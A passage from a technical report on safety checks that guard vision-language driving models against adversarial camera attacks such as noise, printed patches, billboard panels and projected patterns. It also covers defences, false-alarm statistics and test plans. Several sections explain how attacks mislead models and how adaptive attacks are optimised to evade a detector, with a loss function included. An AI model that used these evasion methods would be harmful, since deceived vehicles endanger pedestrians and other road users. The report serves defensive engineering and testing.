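where $b$ is the car's deceleration and $L$ is the delay. They used 7.5 m/s² and 0.01 s, which gave 64 km/h. That implies a $D$ of only about 21 m, although the lidar had a range of 100 m. With the example car's 6 m/s² and a total delay of 0.35 s, including the brakes and the wait for sensor data, the limit falls to about 50 km/h.

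In simulation, Bansal and colleagues deleted the obstacle from the driving software's detections. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as for a car that braked from the start. They also tested the algorithm on real recordings with 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. It appeared to miss 163, but after reviewing these by hand, they attributed all of them to inaccurate labels or to obstacles the algorithm had split in two. Detection took 7 ms on average and 38 ms at worst. Deciding whether to brake took at most 10 ms more, so the check could fit into the example car's time budget.

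Other sources have different weaknesses. Radar measures distance and speed and works in bad weather, but harmless metal objects can cause false readings. Fog and snow shorten lidar's range or create false obstacles. A map shows lanes and permanent speed limits even when an attacker has covered the signs, but it doesn't show pedestrians and may be out of date at roadworks. Earlier frames can reveal that a pedestrian vanished from the picture too quickly to have left the road. They don't help if the camera never showed the pedestrian.

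Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest building three separate sensing systems and going by the majority. If each system misses a danger with probability $p$ per hour, the probability that the majority misses it is at most $3cp^2$, where $c$ is 1 if the errors are independent and higher if they tend to coincide. With $p$ = 0.00001 and $c$ = 1, that is 3 in 10 billion. If an attack disables the camera's detection, the majority misses the danger whenever either of the other two systems does. The probability then rises to about $2p$, or 2 in 100,000, about 67,000 times as high, and an attacker who deceives two of the three systems can determine the result of the vote.

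### What the car does after an alarm

The car's response should depend on what triggered the alarm. If lidar shows an obstacle in the path, the car should brake hard. If a check only flags the camera image as suspicious, sudden braking may be more dangerous than driving on for a moment.

After an alarm, the car can keep following the last path that passed the check. This avoids sudden movements and works well when the alarm lasts only a frame or two. The stored path should end in a stop, in case no new path arrives. But the road may have changed since the model computed that path, and the path may already be wrong if the attack began several frames before the alarm.

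Slowing down gives the other sensors more time and makes any collision less severe. But it is dangerous when the traffic behind is close or fast, and stopping completely can leave the car in a tunnel or just beyond a bend.

Pulling over takes the car out of traffic, but it requires more from the sensors. The car has to find a free space, watch for cyclists and perhaps change lanes, without relying on a camera image that is no longer considered reliable. At 100 km/h, two lane changes of five seconds each cover 278 m. A builder who wants this option needs a second planner that can work from lidar, radar and the map.

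Handing over to a person works only if someone is ready to drive. Jackson and colleagues call even this problematic, because people become less attentive when they only supervise. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 m in that time. The car needs another fallback for those seconds, and a robotaxi may have no driver to hand over to.

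### Braking without a good reason

Unnecessary braking has already injured people. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA investigated 258 vehicles operated by the robotaxi company Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the vehicles contributed to four collisions by braking hard. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist, and three caused injuries. In the two incidents described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1*, the vehicle braked in response to another road user. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crossing, for example, could trigger the braking.

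Zoox acknowledged that its software may have wrongly predicted collisions, and released an update to correct the problem. An output check can make the same mistake even when it has accurate information about the road, because it must also predict where people will go.

The danger of braking for no reason depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose another car follows the example car at 50 km/h with a gap of 10 m, and its driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the example car brakes at 6 m/s², the other car hits it with a speed difference of 22 km/h. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 1.5 m.

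Braking gently at first wastes time when the danger is real. If the example car brakes at 2 m/s² for the first 0.3 s after the pedestrian steps out 22 m ahead, and then at 6 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h instead of stopping just in time. A builder can reserve gentle braking for alarms without a confirmed obstacle, and let lidar or radar trigger full braking at any moment. How often the car brakes unnecessarily then depends on the false-alarm rate of each check.

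The car also needs a rule for ending the fallback. If it returns control to the driving model after a single frame without an alarm, an intermittent alarm will make it brake and accelerate repeatedly. Waiting for ten such frames in a row prevents this and takes one second. But someone who flashes a misleading pattern on a roadside screen twice a second could then keep the car in its fallback for as long as the screen is in view. The fallback therefore has to remain safe for longer than a brief interruption.

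## Whether the check still works when the camera image is attacked

A perception attack can fool both the driving model and its check, because most of the checks in the previous sections use the camera image or values the driving model computes from it. Developers tested most of these checks on jailbreaks, so a builder needs other evidence to estimate how strong perception attacks on driving models are and how likely a check is to fail on the same images as the model it guards.

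### What the attacks achieve

ADvLM, the noise attack from 2024, is strongest when the attacker has full access to the driving model. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents CAD, which needs no access to the model it attacks. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses a small patch to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that isn't there. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) studies patches placed on advertising panels in a driving simulator.

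| Setting | Attack and model | Form of the attack | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | ADvLM on DriveLM, full access | Digital noise | Score 56.6 | Score 39.6 |
| Recorded images | CAD on DriveLM, no access | Digital noise | Score 53.6 | Score 46.3 |
| Recorded images | PhysPatch on GPT-4o | Digital patch | False stop sign in 0% | False stop sign in 40% |
| Simulator | CAD on LMDrive | Digital noise | Driving score 49.3 | Driving score 40.0 |
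| Simulator | Patches on Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD | Panel in the scene | Unsafe advice in 4–6% of frames | Unsafe advice in 74–76% of frames |
| Small robots | CAD on Dolphins | Printed patches | 13 of 18 runs completed | 2 of 18 runs completed |
| Prototype vehicle | ADvLM on Dolphins | Digital noise | Left its route in 0 of 10 runs | Left its route in 7 of 10 runs |

The two DriveLM rows use different scoring, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

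ADvLM is much more effective when the attacker has access to the model. When Zhang and colleagues computed its noise on Dolphins and used it on DriveLM, the score fell by 7.5 points instead of 17. Even with full access, the average drop shrank to 6.6 points when they tested each scene with five wordings of the same instruction. In Wang and colleagues' simulator test, ADvLM without access to the model lowered LMDrive's driving score by only 2.3 points, which is within the normal variation between runs. With full access, Zhang and colleagues had raised the simulator's measures of collisions with vehicles and with fixed objects to about three and a half times their usual level.

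The PhysPatch attack covers about 1 percent of the image. Guo and colleagues tested it on 992 street scenes and 12 models, and between 10.9 and 40.3 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. They left out specialised driving models, which they consider too closely fitted to particular datasets. Their real-world test covered only ten scenes, and they published no success rate for it.

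Fernandez and colleagues simulated two situations. In one, the car approaches a pedestrian on a crossing at 30 km/h, with a one-square-metre patch on a bus shelter. In the other, the car passes a billboard at 85 km/h, and the patch is meant to make the model advise turning right, into a concrete barrier. They counted unsafe recommendations, not collisions, so the 74 to 76 percent doesn't show how often the car would have crashed.

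### Small robots, a prototype and a real car

The 18 CAD runs with patches used two small commercial robots, JetBot and LIMO, on a model road. Dolphins output commands such as "keep going straight", and a second language model converted them into wheel speeds and steering angles. Wang and colleagues stuck printed patches on a stop sign and on a robot that served as an obstacle. One robot drove past the sign and the other hit the obstacle.

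Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 and 2 completed runs. However, the test compared patches with no patches, so part of the effect may come from just covering areas of the sign. The robots also failed in 5 of 18 runs without an attack.

The prototype vehicle in the ADvLM test was closer to a real car, but the attack was less realistic. Zhang and colleagues added the noise directly to the camera's digital output, which a real attacker could do only by breaking into the car's systems or tampering with the camera. The vehicle left its route in seven runs, and it gave a warning and braked within half a second in only two of them.

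The most recent test with a real car concerns stereo depth. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different places in their images, and the distance $z$ follows from that shift:

$$z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 m apart, a fence 20 m away shifts by 15 pixels. If its slats repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a slat in one image with its neighbour in the other. The shift then appears to be 25 or 5 pixels, and the fence seems to be 12 m or 60 m away.

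*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a University of Florida press release, describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. Another car's perception system misjudged part of that vehicle as close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The press release reports that this weakness affects both traditional algorithms and AI models, but it gives no success rates. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that the same error can happen without an attacker.

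If a carmaker uses stereo depth to check whether the driving model has missed an obstacle, a pattern like this interferes with the check itself, and the car may brake even if the driving model's output is correct. Rampazzi's team also developed software that recognizes repeated patterns and avoids choosing a wrong depth. A carmaker could use this detection to mark the stereo reading as unreliable and rely on lidar or radar for that part of the scene.

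### Countermeasures against CAD

Wang and colleagues tried several defences against CAD. Higher scores are better:

| | Dolphins | DriveLM | LMDrive (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 44.9 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Attack, no defence | 34.7 | 46.3 | 40.0 |
| Total variation minimisation | 26.1 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Median filter | 35.0 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| Learned purifier (NRP) | 39.6 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
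| Detection by bit-depth reduction | 35.2 | 47.9 | 45.3 |
| Rules for the model's output | 35.2 | 48.0 | 41.4 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 35.6 | 46.8 | 44.5 |

The purifier recovered about 80 percent of the loss on LMDrive, 48 percent on Dolphins and 6 percent on DriveLM. Every test used the same attack, so the results don't show how the defences would do against an attacker who had prepared for them.

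The output rules replaced extreme commands, such as sharp steering, with milder ones. On LMDrive, they recovered only 15 percent of the loss. A deceived model can cause a crash with an ordinary command such as "continue", which a limit on steering doesn't block.

The detection result is the most relevant to a safety check. According to Wang and colleagues, the system replaced each image it flagged with a clean counterpart. If that was the original image, then judging by the scores, the detector flagged only about 5 percent of the attacks on Dolphins, 22 percent on DriveLM and 57 percent on LMDrive. These estimates are rough because they assume that the flagged images were typical of the rest.

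### When the check reads the same corrupted features

Suppose an adversarial patch makes the vision encoder miss a pedestrian at a crossing. The language model then receives vectors that represent an empty crossing, and its hidden states resemble those for a crossing that really is empty. A check that reads these hidden states can raise an alarm only if the patch leaves some other trace in them.

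Some attacks leave a trace in the model's attention maps, which show how strongly it draws on each part of the image. On clean inputs, DriveLM's maps for different wordings and viewpoints were 89 percent similar by one measure. ADvLM, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, reduced this to 27 percent. A moving car gets a new viewpoint with every frame, so a check could compare the maps from successive frames without an extra query. Zhang and colleagues used the maps to explain their attack and didn't test whether they could help detect it. An attacker who knew about such a check could look for noise that keeps the maps stable.

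A separate detector has its own encoder, but that encoder may have the same weaknesses as the driving model's. The detectors VLMShield, J-DAPT and JailDAM all use CLIP. The driving model Dolphins also has a CLIP image encoder, and the attacks CAD and PhysPatch both use CLIP models to compute their changes to the image.

Choosing a different encoder helps only in some cases. Wang and colleagues computed CAD's noise with five models and tested each version on Dolphins. Noise computed with CLIP lowered Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7. Noise computed with BLIP lowered it just as much, but noise computed with VLMo lowered it only to 41.5. Builders who want the detector's encoder and the driving model's encoder to fail on different images therefore have to test the particular pair they plan to use.

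*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, warns that combining data from different sensors can amplify the effects of an attack, and that perception errors pass into planning and control with little or no human oversight. If the car merges camera and lidar data into one list of obstacles, a false camera reading may remove an obstacle that the lidar detected. A lidar check should therefore use the lidar's own readings instead of the merged list.

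### When a deceived car says "the road is clear"

When an attacked camera image misleads a driving model, the instruction and the model's answer both look ordinary. In the crossing test, the Dolphins model mentioned the pedestrian in 92 percent of frames without the patch and in 21 percent with it. One of its false descriptions began "The road ahead is clear".

If an attacked camera image causes the model to output a false statement that the road is clear, HiddenDetect and SafeProbing are unlikely to flag it. They check for signs of harmful content, and the same statement would be correct and harmless if the road were clear.

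A builder who wants to refit NEARSIDE or Contrastive Scoring for driving can start with CADA, a dataset that Wang and colleagues compiled. It has 18,808 attacked examples, most of them road scenes with noise at four strengths. It also includes 560 attacked images of traffic signs. All of the examples come from one attack method, CAD, so a detector trained on them may learn to recognize that method's noise and miss other attacks, such as a patch on a bus shelter.

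Comparing the model's description with its advice would catch some attacks. In the billboard test, LeapVAD mentioned the barrier in 52 percent of frames and advised turning towards it in 82 percent, so it must have done both in at least 34 percent. The minimum is also 34 percent for OmniDrive, and it is 27 percent for Dolphins. If the model already writes a description, a simple rule could flag these contradictions almost instantly. But the rule can't flag frames in which the model missed the barrier, because the description and the advice then agree.

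### When the attacker knows the check

An attacker with a copy of the driving model and the check can search for an image that misleads the model but still passes the check. Researchers have used this method to evade detectors that read a model's internal signals.

The check may not make the attack much harder. Dolphins takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, which contain 338,688 colour values. NEARSIDE compares a single score with a threshold, so an attacker who can alter all those values only has to keep that score below the threshold to pass the check. A printed patch gives the attacker fewer values to alter and has to work from many distances and angles, so it should be harder to both mislead the model and pass the check with a patch than with digital noise.

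Keeping the check secret helps somewhat, as ADvLM's weaker results without access to its targets suggest. But relying on secrecy is risky, because CAD and PhysPatch had considerable success without such access. An attacker can also buy a car and test signs or patches on it in private.

### Two checks that fail together

Two checks can fail on the same images, just as the models in an ensemble can. If each check misses 5 percent of attacks, 0.25 percent (0.05 × 0.05) get past both checks when their failures are independent, and up to 5 percent when their failures share a cause.

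Most real pairs probably lie between these extremes. Let $p$ be the share of attacks that each check misses, and $c$ the share that defeats both through a common cause, such as a weakness in the same encoder. If the other failures are independent, both checks miss

$$c + \frac{(p-c)^2}{1-c}$$

| Attacks with a common cause | Missed by both checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.70% |
| 1% | 1.16% |
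| 2.5% | 2.56% |
| 5% | 5% |

If a common cause defeats both checks in just 1 percent of attacks, they are more than four times as likely to fail together. Adding a third check with the same weakness lowers the joint failure rate only from 1.16 to 1.01 percent. A builder would do better to replace one of the original two with a check that uses different data, such as the lidar check in the previous section.

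These percentages describe attacks picked at random, but an attacker can choose which attack to use. Even if only 0.25 percent of patch designs get past both checks, someone who can try 1,000 designs on a copy of the system has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

### Many frames with the same patch

A car gets many chances to detect a patch as it approaches. In the crossing test, the patch comes into view at about 30 m. At 30 km/h, the example car needs about 9 m to stop, including delays, so an alarm would be in time if it came within roughly the first 2.5 s, or 25 frames.

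All 25 frames show the same patch, so the check's misses may not be independent. If the check can't detect 5 percent of patches from any distance, it misses 5 percent of attacks however many frames the car receives. If it instead missed 5 percent of frames independently, it would practically never miss all 25. A test on single images can give a 5 percent miss rate in either case.

An attack can make the driving model itself give unsafe advice for several frames in a row. In simulations by Fernandez and colleagues, the longest run of unsafe advice averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, depending on the model and the scene. They sampled two frames a second, so these runs lasted about three seconds or more. They conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop the attack, and in the example car, five frames cover only half a second.

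The changing view helps a little. LeapVAD's advice improved as the car got closer, and between 3 and 7.5 m from the patch the attack succeeded in only 45 to 62.5 percent of frames. But by then the example car could no longer stop before the crossing.

### How hard it is to attack a real camera

A printed patch has to work in sun and shade, from different angles and through a camera that adjusts its exposure. PhysPatch changes colour values by at most 16 steps out of 255, and a passing cloud can change them by more. In the crossing simulation, the attack was most effective between 10 and 25 m.

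Some attacks that work on a computer fail when printed. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simply repeating a computed texture misleads stereo depth software in digital tests but works poorly as a physical patch. This is evidence that digital results overstate the danger, but the paper's redesigned patch did deceive a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

Other researchers have got past these difficulties. *DoubleStar* (Zhou, 2021) used projected light to make a commercial drone detect a nonexistent obstacle half a metre away in daytime. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that blends an object into the background for stereo cameras, and reports that it works under varying light, weather and viewpoints. Printed signs with instructions, like those in CHAI, are easier still because ordinary lettering is designed to be legible from many angles.

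Physical conditions therefore make attacks harder to carry out and less reliable, but a builder can't count on them to stop an attacker who keeps trying. Too few tests on real vehicles have been published to estimate how often such an attack would succeed in traffic.

### Driving models that resist older attacks

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, report that VLMs can be much harder to deceive than conventional vision networks. They trained six VLMs to recognize traffic signs, keep a car in its lane and detect vehicles, and call the results V2LMs. They then tested them on three kinds of attack that none of the models had met in training:

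| Task and attack | Accuracy lost by conventional networks | Accuracy lost by V2LMs | V2LM average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, cast shadows | 39 and 73 points | 9–16 points | 12.7 points |
| Lane keeping, patch on the road | 40 points | 0–14 points | 7.8 points |
| Vehicle detection, camouflage | 35 points | 0–7 points | 5.4 points |

The V2LM figures are for models trained on one task each. These models lost 8.7 points of accuracy on average, slightly more than the "less than 8%" the paper states but far less than the conventional networks lost. The V2LMs also needed no training on attacked images. For one conventional network, such training raised accuracy on attacked signs from 56 to 69 percent but lowered accuracy on clean signs from about 95 to 74 percent.

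These results seem to contradict the simulations in which patches misled three driving VLMs in about three-quarters of frames. The results probably differ because the V2LM study used shadows, road patches and camouflage that other researchers had designed to deceive conventional networks, whereas Fernandez and colleagues designed their patches for VLMs. The V2LM study therefore shows that V2LMs resist attacks designed for a different kind of network well, but not how they would cope with an attack designed for them.

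The results support using two different kinds of network. On signs with shadows, a conventional network was wrong in 44 percent of cases and NVILA-8B, one of the V2LMs, in 14 percent. Both were therefore wrong on the same case at most 14 percent of the time, or about 6 percent if their errors were independent. A car could compare the two answers and raise an alarm when they differ, although the conventional network's frequent errors would cause many alarms during such an attack.

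Speed is still a problem. MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured 851 ms for LLaVA-7B and 80 ms for NVILA on a data-centre card. NVILA just fits into the 85 ms available to a parallel detector, but it would probably take longer on an in-car computer with slower memory. Storing LLaVA's weights in fewer bits should save time, but in their tests it slowed the model to 2.2 s with eight bits per weight and 11.7 s with four.

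### Guarantees against patches and their cost

Testing can show only that a defence stopped the attacks someone tried. A certified patch defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a certain size. MohajerAnsari and colleagues say that provable defences in general take a lot of computation and are hard to scale. Two simple designs for patch defences show why.

The first design covers part of the image with a mask and queries the model again, once for each position of the mask. The masks must overlap so that at least one of them completely hides any patch of the permitted size. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $p$ pixels wide and $K$ mask positions in each direction, each mask must have a width of

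$$m = p + \left\lceil\frac{n-p+1}{K}\right\rceil - 1$$

With $n$ = 224, $p$ = 32 and $K$ = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide, and there are 36 of them.

If an attacker uses a patch to hide a pedestrian, one of the 36 masks covers the patch, so the copy of the image with that mask is the same as it would have been without the attack. If the model answers "brake" for that copy, and the car brakes whenever any copy gets that answer, no patch of the permitted size can prevent the car from braking. The bus-shelter panel filled 5 to 7 percent of the image's width at the critical moment, below the 14 percent this example permits.

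The proof holds only if there is one patch and the model still recognizes the pedestrian with the mask in place. The second condition fails if the mask hides the pedestrian too. The rule protects only against missed braking. A patch that creates a false stop sign, as PhysPatch does, remains visible in many of the masked copies, and the car brakes if even one copy gets the answer "brake". Raising an alarm whenever the answers disagree would instead cause false alarms on clean images, because some masks would hide a small or distant pedestrian.

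At 99 ms per query, Alpamayo-R1 would take 3.6 s to run 36 queries, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 50 m. Even a small network that needs 5 ms per copy would take 180 ms to process 36 copies one after another.

The second design needs only one forward pass. A special network divides the image into many small overlapping windows and computes a separate vote for each. A patch can change only the votes of the windows it touches. If it touches at most $k$ windows, it can move at most $k$ votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, so it can't change the result when the lead is greater than $2k$. One pass is enough for this guarantee because a patch is confined to one area, whereas randomised smoothing can't give a guarantee from a single noisy copy.

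A 224-pixel image has 625 windows if they are 32 pixels wide and placed every 8 pixels. A 32-pixel patch touches at most 64 of them, and each could switch its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the result is guaranteed only if the lead is more than 128 votes. That is realistic for a cropped picture of a traffic sign, because the sign fills most of the windows. A pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 pixels tall appears in at most 48 windows, fewer than the patch can change, so the vote can't guarantee that the car will detect them.

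A builder can't apply this proof directly to an existing driving VLM. The VLM's vision encoder usually combines information from all parts of the image, so one patch can affect every vector the language model receives. The voting network would have to run as a separate detector, and the guarantee would cover only that detector's answer.

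## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the check

A car runs its safety check so often that even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent alarms. At ten frames a second, it runs 36,000 checks an hour. VLMShield, the small detector that Qi and colleagues built for chatbots, wrongly flagged 0.16 percent of harmless inputs on one benchmark and 3.67 percent on another. In a car, those rates would give about 58 and 1,300 false alarms an hour.

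The same detector could work well for a chatbot. If it wrongly flags 0.16 percent of harmless prompts, someone who sends 50 of them a day would see a false alarm about every 12 days.

### From a tolerable number of alarms to a threshold

A builder can start by deciding how many false alarms are acceptable. At ten frames per second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours is one in 36 million frames, or about 3 in 100 million. A fleet of a thousand robotaxis that each drive ten hours a day would still have ten false alarms a day, and braking hard in response to one can cause a rear-end collision.

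The builder sets the threshold so that only the permitted share of harmless frames scores above it, then measures how many attacks the check catches at that threshold.

An invented example shows the drawback of a strict limit. Suppose the scores of harmless frames follow a normal distribution. The scores of attacked frames have the same spread, but their average is five standard deviations higher, which is a very good separation.

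| Permitted false alarms | Rate per frame | Threshold, in standard deviations above the harmless average | Attacked frames caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 an hour | 0.16% | 2.95 | 98% |
| 1 an hour | 0.0028% | 4.03 | 83% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.0000028% | 5.43 | 33% |

In real driving, odd scenes may produce extreme scores more often than a normal distribution predicts. The builder also can't read the strictest threshold directly from a small dataset, because only one frame in 1,000 hours of harmless driving should exceed it on average. Fitting a curve to the highest recorded scores gives an estimate, but it assumes that scores from unrecorded scenes will follow the same curve.

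Using two thresholds can reduce the conflict. The car in the example could ease off the accelerator at 4.03, where false alarms would occur once an hour, and start its fallback manoeuvre only at 5.43.

Small shifts in the scores can sharply raise the false-alarm rate. When Qi and colleagues made VLMShield stricter by raising the required probability that an input is harmless from 0.5 to 0.6, false alarms on the harder benchmark rose from 3.67 to 9.54 percent, and at 0.7 they reached 16.16 percent. A dirty lens, a new camera or an updated encoder could have the same effect by lowering the estimated probabilities, so the builder has to remeasure the false-alarm rate after every such change.

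### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to act only when the check flags several frames in a row. If the check flags each harmless frame independently with probability $p$, it flags $k$ given frames in a row with probability $p^k$. If $p$ is 0.16 percent, requiring three frames would cut false alarms from 58 an hour to about one every 6,800 hours.

But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their errors aren't independent. Let $r$ be the chance that a flagged harmless frame is followed by another flagged one. False alarms then come in episodes with an average length of $1/(1-r)$ frames, and the number of episodes per hour that reach $k$ frames is

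$$36{,}000\;p\,(1-r)\,r^{k-1}$$

With $r$ = 0.9, an average episode lasts ten frames, or one second. The table uses a rate of 0.16 percent and counts each episode as one alarm:

| Frames required | Added delay | Distance at 50 km/h | False alarms, independent frames | False alarms, $r$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 58 an hour | 5.8 an hour |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | one in 11 hours | 5.2 an hour |
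| 3 | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | one in 6,800 hours | 4.7 an hour |
| 5 | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | one in 2.6 billion hours | 3.8 an hour |

With $r$ = 0.9, getting down to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would mean waiting for more than 80 frames in a row, or about eight seconds. Even a much shorter delay is dangerous. If the alarm is the only thing that makes the example car brake for the pedestrian 22 m ahead, waiting for three frames means the car hits them at about 19 km/h instead of stopping just in time.

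Requiring an unbroken run also makes the check miss more attacks. If the check has a 95 percent chance of flagging each attacked frame, independently of the others, it has a 94 percent chance of flagging three in a row within the first five. Requiring any three of the last five frames to be flagged raises this to 99.9 percent, but gives about six times as many false alarms when frames are independent.

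A builder can estimate $r$ from recorded drives by counting how often one flagged frame follows another. If $r$ is high, waiting for more frames helps little, and a second source of evidence, such as lidar, is more useful.

### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often attacks happen. If a car meets $a$ attacks per hour, the check catches a share $d$ of them, and it raises $f$ false alarms per hour, the share of real alarms is

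$$\frac{a\,d}{a\,d + f}$$

Suppose a car is attacked once in 10,000 hours, an invented figure, and the check catches 95 percent of attacks. If the check raises 58 false alarms an hour, about one alarm in 600,000 is real. If it raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours, then 10,000 hours of driving produce, on average, ten false alarms and 0.95 real ones, so about one alarm in 12 is real.

The results look very different on a benchmark, because attacks often make up half of it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.16 percent, the same check would raise 4,750 real alarms and eight false ones on 5,000 attacked and 5,000 harmless images, so 99.8 percent of its alarms would be real.

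Nearly all alarms on the road will be false, so the car's response has to be safe in ordinary traffic. A remote operator who reviews the alarms may also start to dismiss them. Some alarms are useful even without an attacker, for example if low sun has made the driving model miss a cyclist. The builder should count those separately from alarms in scenes the model interpreted correctly.

### What a test without failures proves

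If a check fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the rule of three puts the 95 percent upper limit on its false alarm rate at about 3/n. For example, VLMShield flagged none of the roughly 4,400 harmless inputs that Qi and colleagues kept out of its training data. Its true false alarm rate could still be 0.07 percent, which would mean about 25 false alarms an hour in a car that runs the check ten times a second.

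To show that a check raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, testers need 3,000 hours of driving without a false alarm. Twenty cars driving eight hours a day would take 19 days. If one false alarm does occur, testers need about 4,700 hours in total.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the conditions in which the car will drive. Three thousand hours on one sunny route give little information about how the check performs in snow. Another easy mistake is to count each frame of an attack as a separate trial. If testers film 100 different patches for 25 frames each and the check catches all of them, they have 100 independent trials, not 2,500, so the miss rate could be as high as 3 percent rather than 0.12 percent.

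The tests below start with timing, because the other results don't matter if the check is too slow. Tests on harmless scenes come next so that the builder can set the threshold before the attack tests.

### Test 1: the slowest runs on the vehicle's own computer

Testers should run the check on the car's computer together with the driving model, all the cameras and every other program that runs during a drive. The computer should be hot, because many processors slow down to avoid overheating. The test inputs should include the cases that take longest, such as long commands or a poster that triggers a slow second stage.

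Qi and colleagues report an average of 0.34 s for VLMShield, which doesn't show how long the slowest runs take. Tests in the car need to record when each verdict arrives and whether the car has already sent the command being checked.

A run of 30,000 decisions takes 50 minutes. If no verdict is late, the rule of three puts the share of late verdicts below 1 in 10,000. But one background task can delay several verdicts at once, so testers should repeat the run on many journeys.

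The check fails if its verdict arrives after the command, or if running it makes the driving model miss its own deadline. The most dangerous failure occurs when software treats a missing verdict as a pass. Testers can look for this by stopping the check's program during a drive on a closed track and confirming that the car begins its fallback manoeuvre.

### Test 2: harmless but unusual scenes

Ordinary driving recordings contain few of the scenes that cause false alarms. Testers should add tunnel exits, wet roads at night, roadworks, advertisements showing people, lorries carrying traffic signs, and pedestrians in costume. VLMShield's 3.67 percent came from a benchmark that wasn't in its training data.

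A good overall alarm rate can hide a serious weakness. A rate of 0.16 percent could mean the check flags every frame for 5.8 seconds of each hour. If that always happens at the same tunnel exit, every car in the fleet will brake there. Testers should therefore report the rate for each type of scene and look for places where alarms cluster.

The builder can add the problem scenes to the training data, but then needs new recordings to test the result. Once the false-alarm rate is acceptable, the threshold stays fixed. If the builder changes it after seeing the attack results, this test has to start again.

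### Test 3: attacks absent from the training data

The builder trains the check on all but one type of attack, tests it on the type left out, and repeats this for each type. For a car, the types should include noise, patches, signs with instructions, projected patterns and corrupted commands.

Averages are misleading here too. Qi and colleagues also tested SelfReminder, a defence that wraps each request in a reminder to behave safely. With Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 26 percent of attacks got through across seven test sets, but the rate was 8 percent for one set of text-based jailbreaks and 80 percent for HADES, an attack that hides harmful intent in altered images. A check with a gap that large fails the test whatever its average, because an attacker can choose the type of attack that works.

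Testers should first run each attack with the check switched off and keep only those that mislead the driving model. Otherwise, they will credit the check with catching attacks that would have done nothing.

### Test 4: attacks designed to pass the check

For this test, the attackers get the driving model, the check and its threshold. In the adaptive attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on VLMShield, the program minimised

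$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{evade}}, \qquad L_{\text{evade}} = -\ln P(\text{harmless})$$

The first term is low when the guarded model gives a harmful answer. The second is low when VLMShield considers the input harmless: it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about passing the check. These are the results when the program altered the text and the image together:

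| Weight $\lambda$ | Passed VLMShield | Produced a harmful answer | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63% | 100% | 1.63% |
| 0.5 | 4.83% | 42.74% | 2.06% |
| 1 | 6.02% | 12.37% | 0.74% |

The middle weight was the most dangerous of the three, so testers have to try several weights. They should also search for the highest value, because a published summary may understate it. The VLMShield paper's introduction gives a maximum of 1.41 percent, but this table alone contains two higher figures.

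In a car, $L_{\text{attack}}$ would measure how far the driving model is from planning the path the attacker wants, such as one through a pedestrian. $L_{\text{evade}}$ would be computed from the check's score.

A low success rate may only mean that the attack program was weak. The program should succeed easily with the check switched off, and more often when allowed to change more pixels or run longer. Testers also need to state how much effort they allowed. Qi and colleagues' text attack ran for 500 rounds with 512 candidates each. If the success rate keeps rising with more rounds and approaches the rate without a check, the check has failed, even if the success rate was low at 500 rounds.

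*VLMGuard* (2024), which presents a detector that learns from unlabelled prompts, points out that attackers can study any published detector. It recommends using its own as one of several layers of defence.

### Test 5: collisions in a closed loop

The last test measures whether the check makes the car safer. Testers run the same simulated scenarios with and without an attack, and with the check on and off. Small errors can add up over a drive, as they did in the ReasonBreak tests. The simulation needs traffic behind the car, because otherwise unnecessary braking has no consequences.

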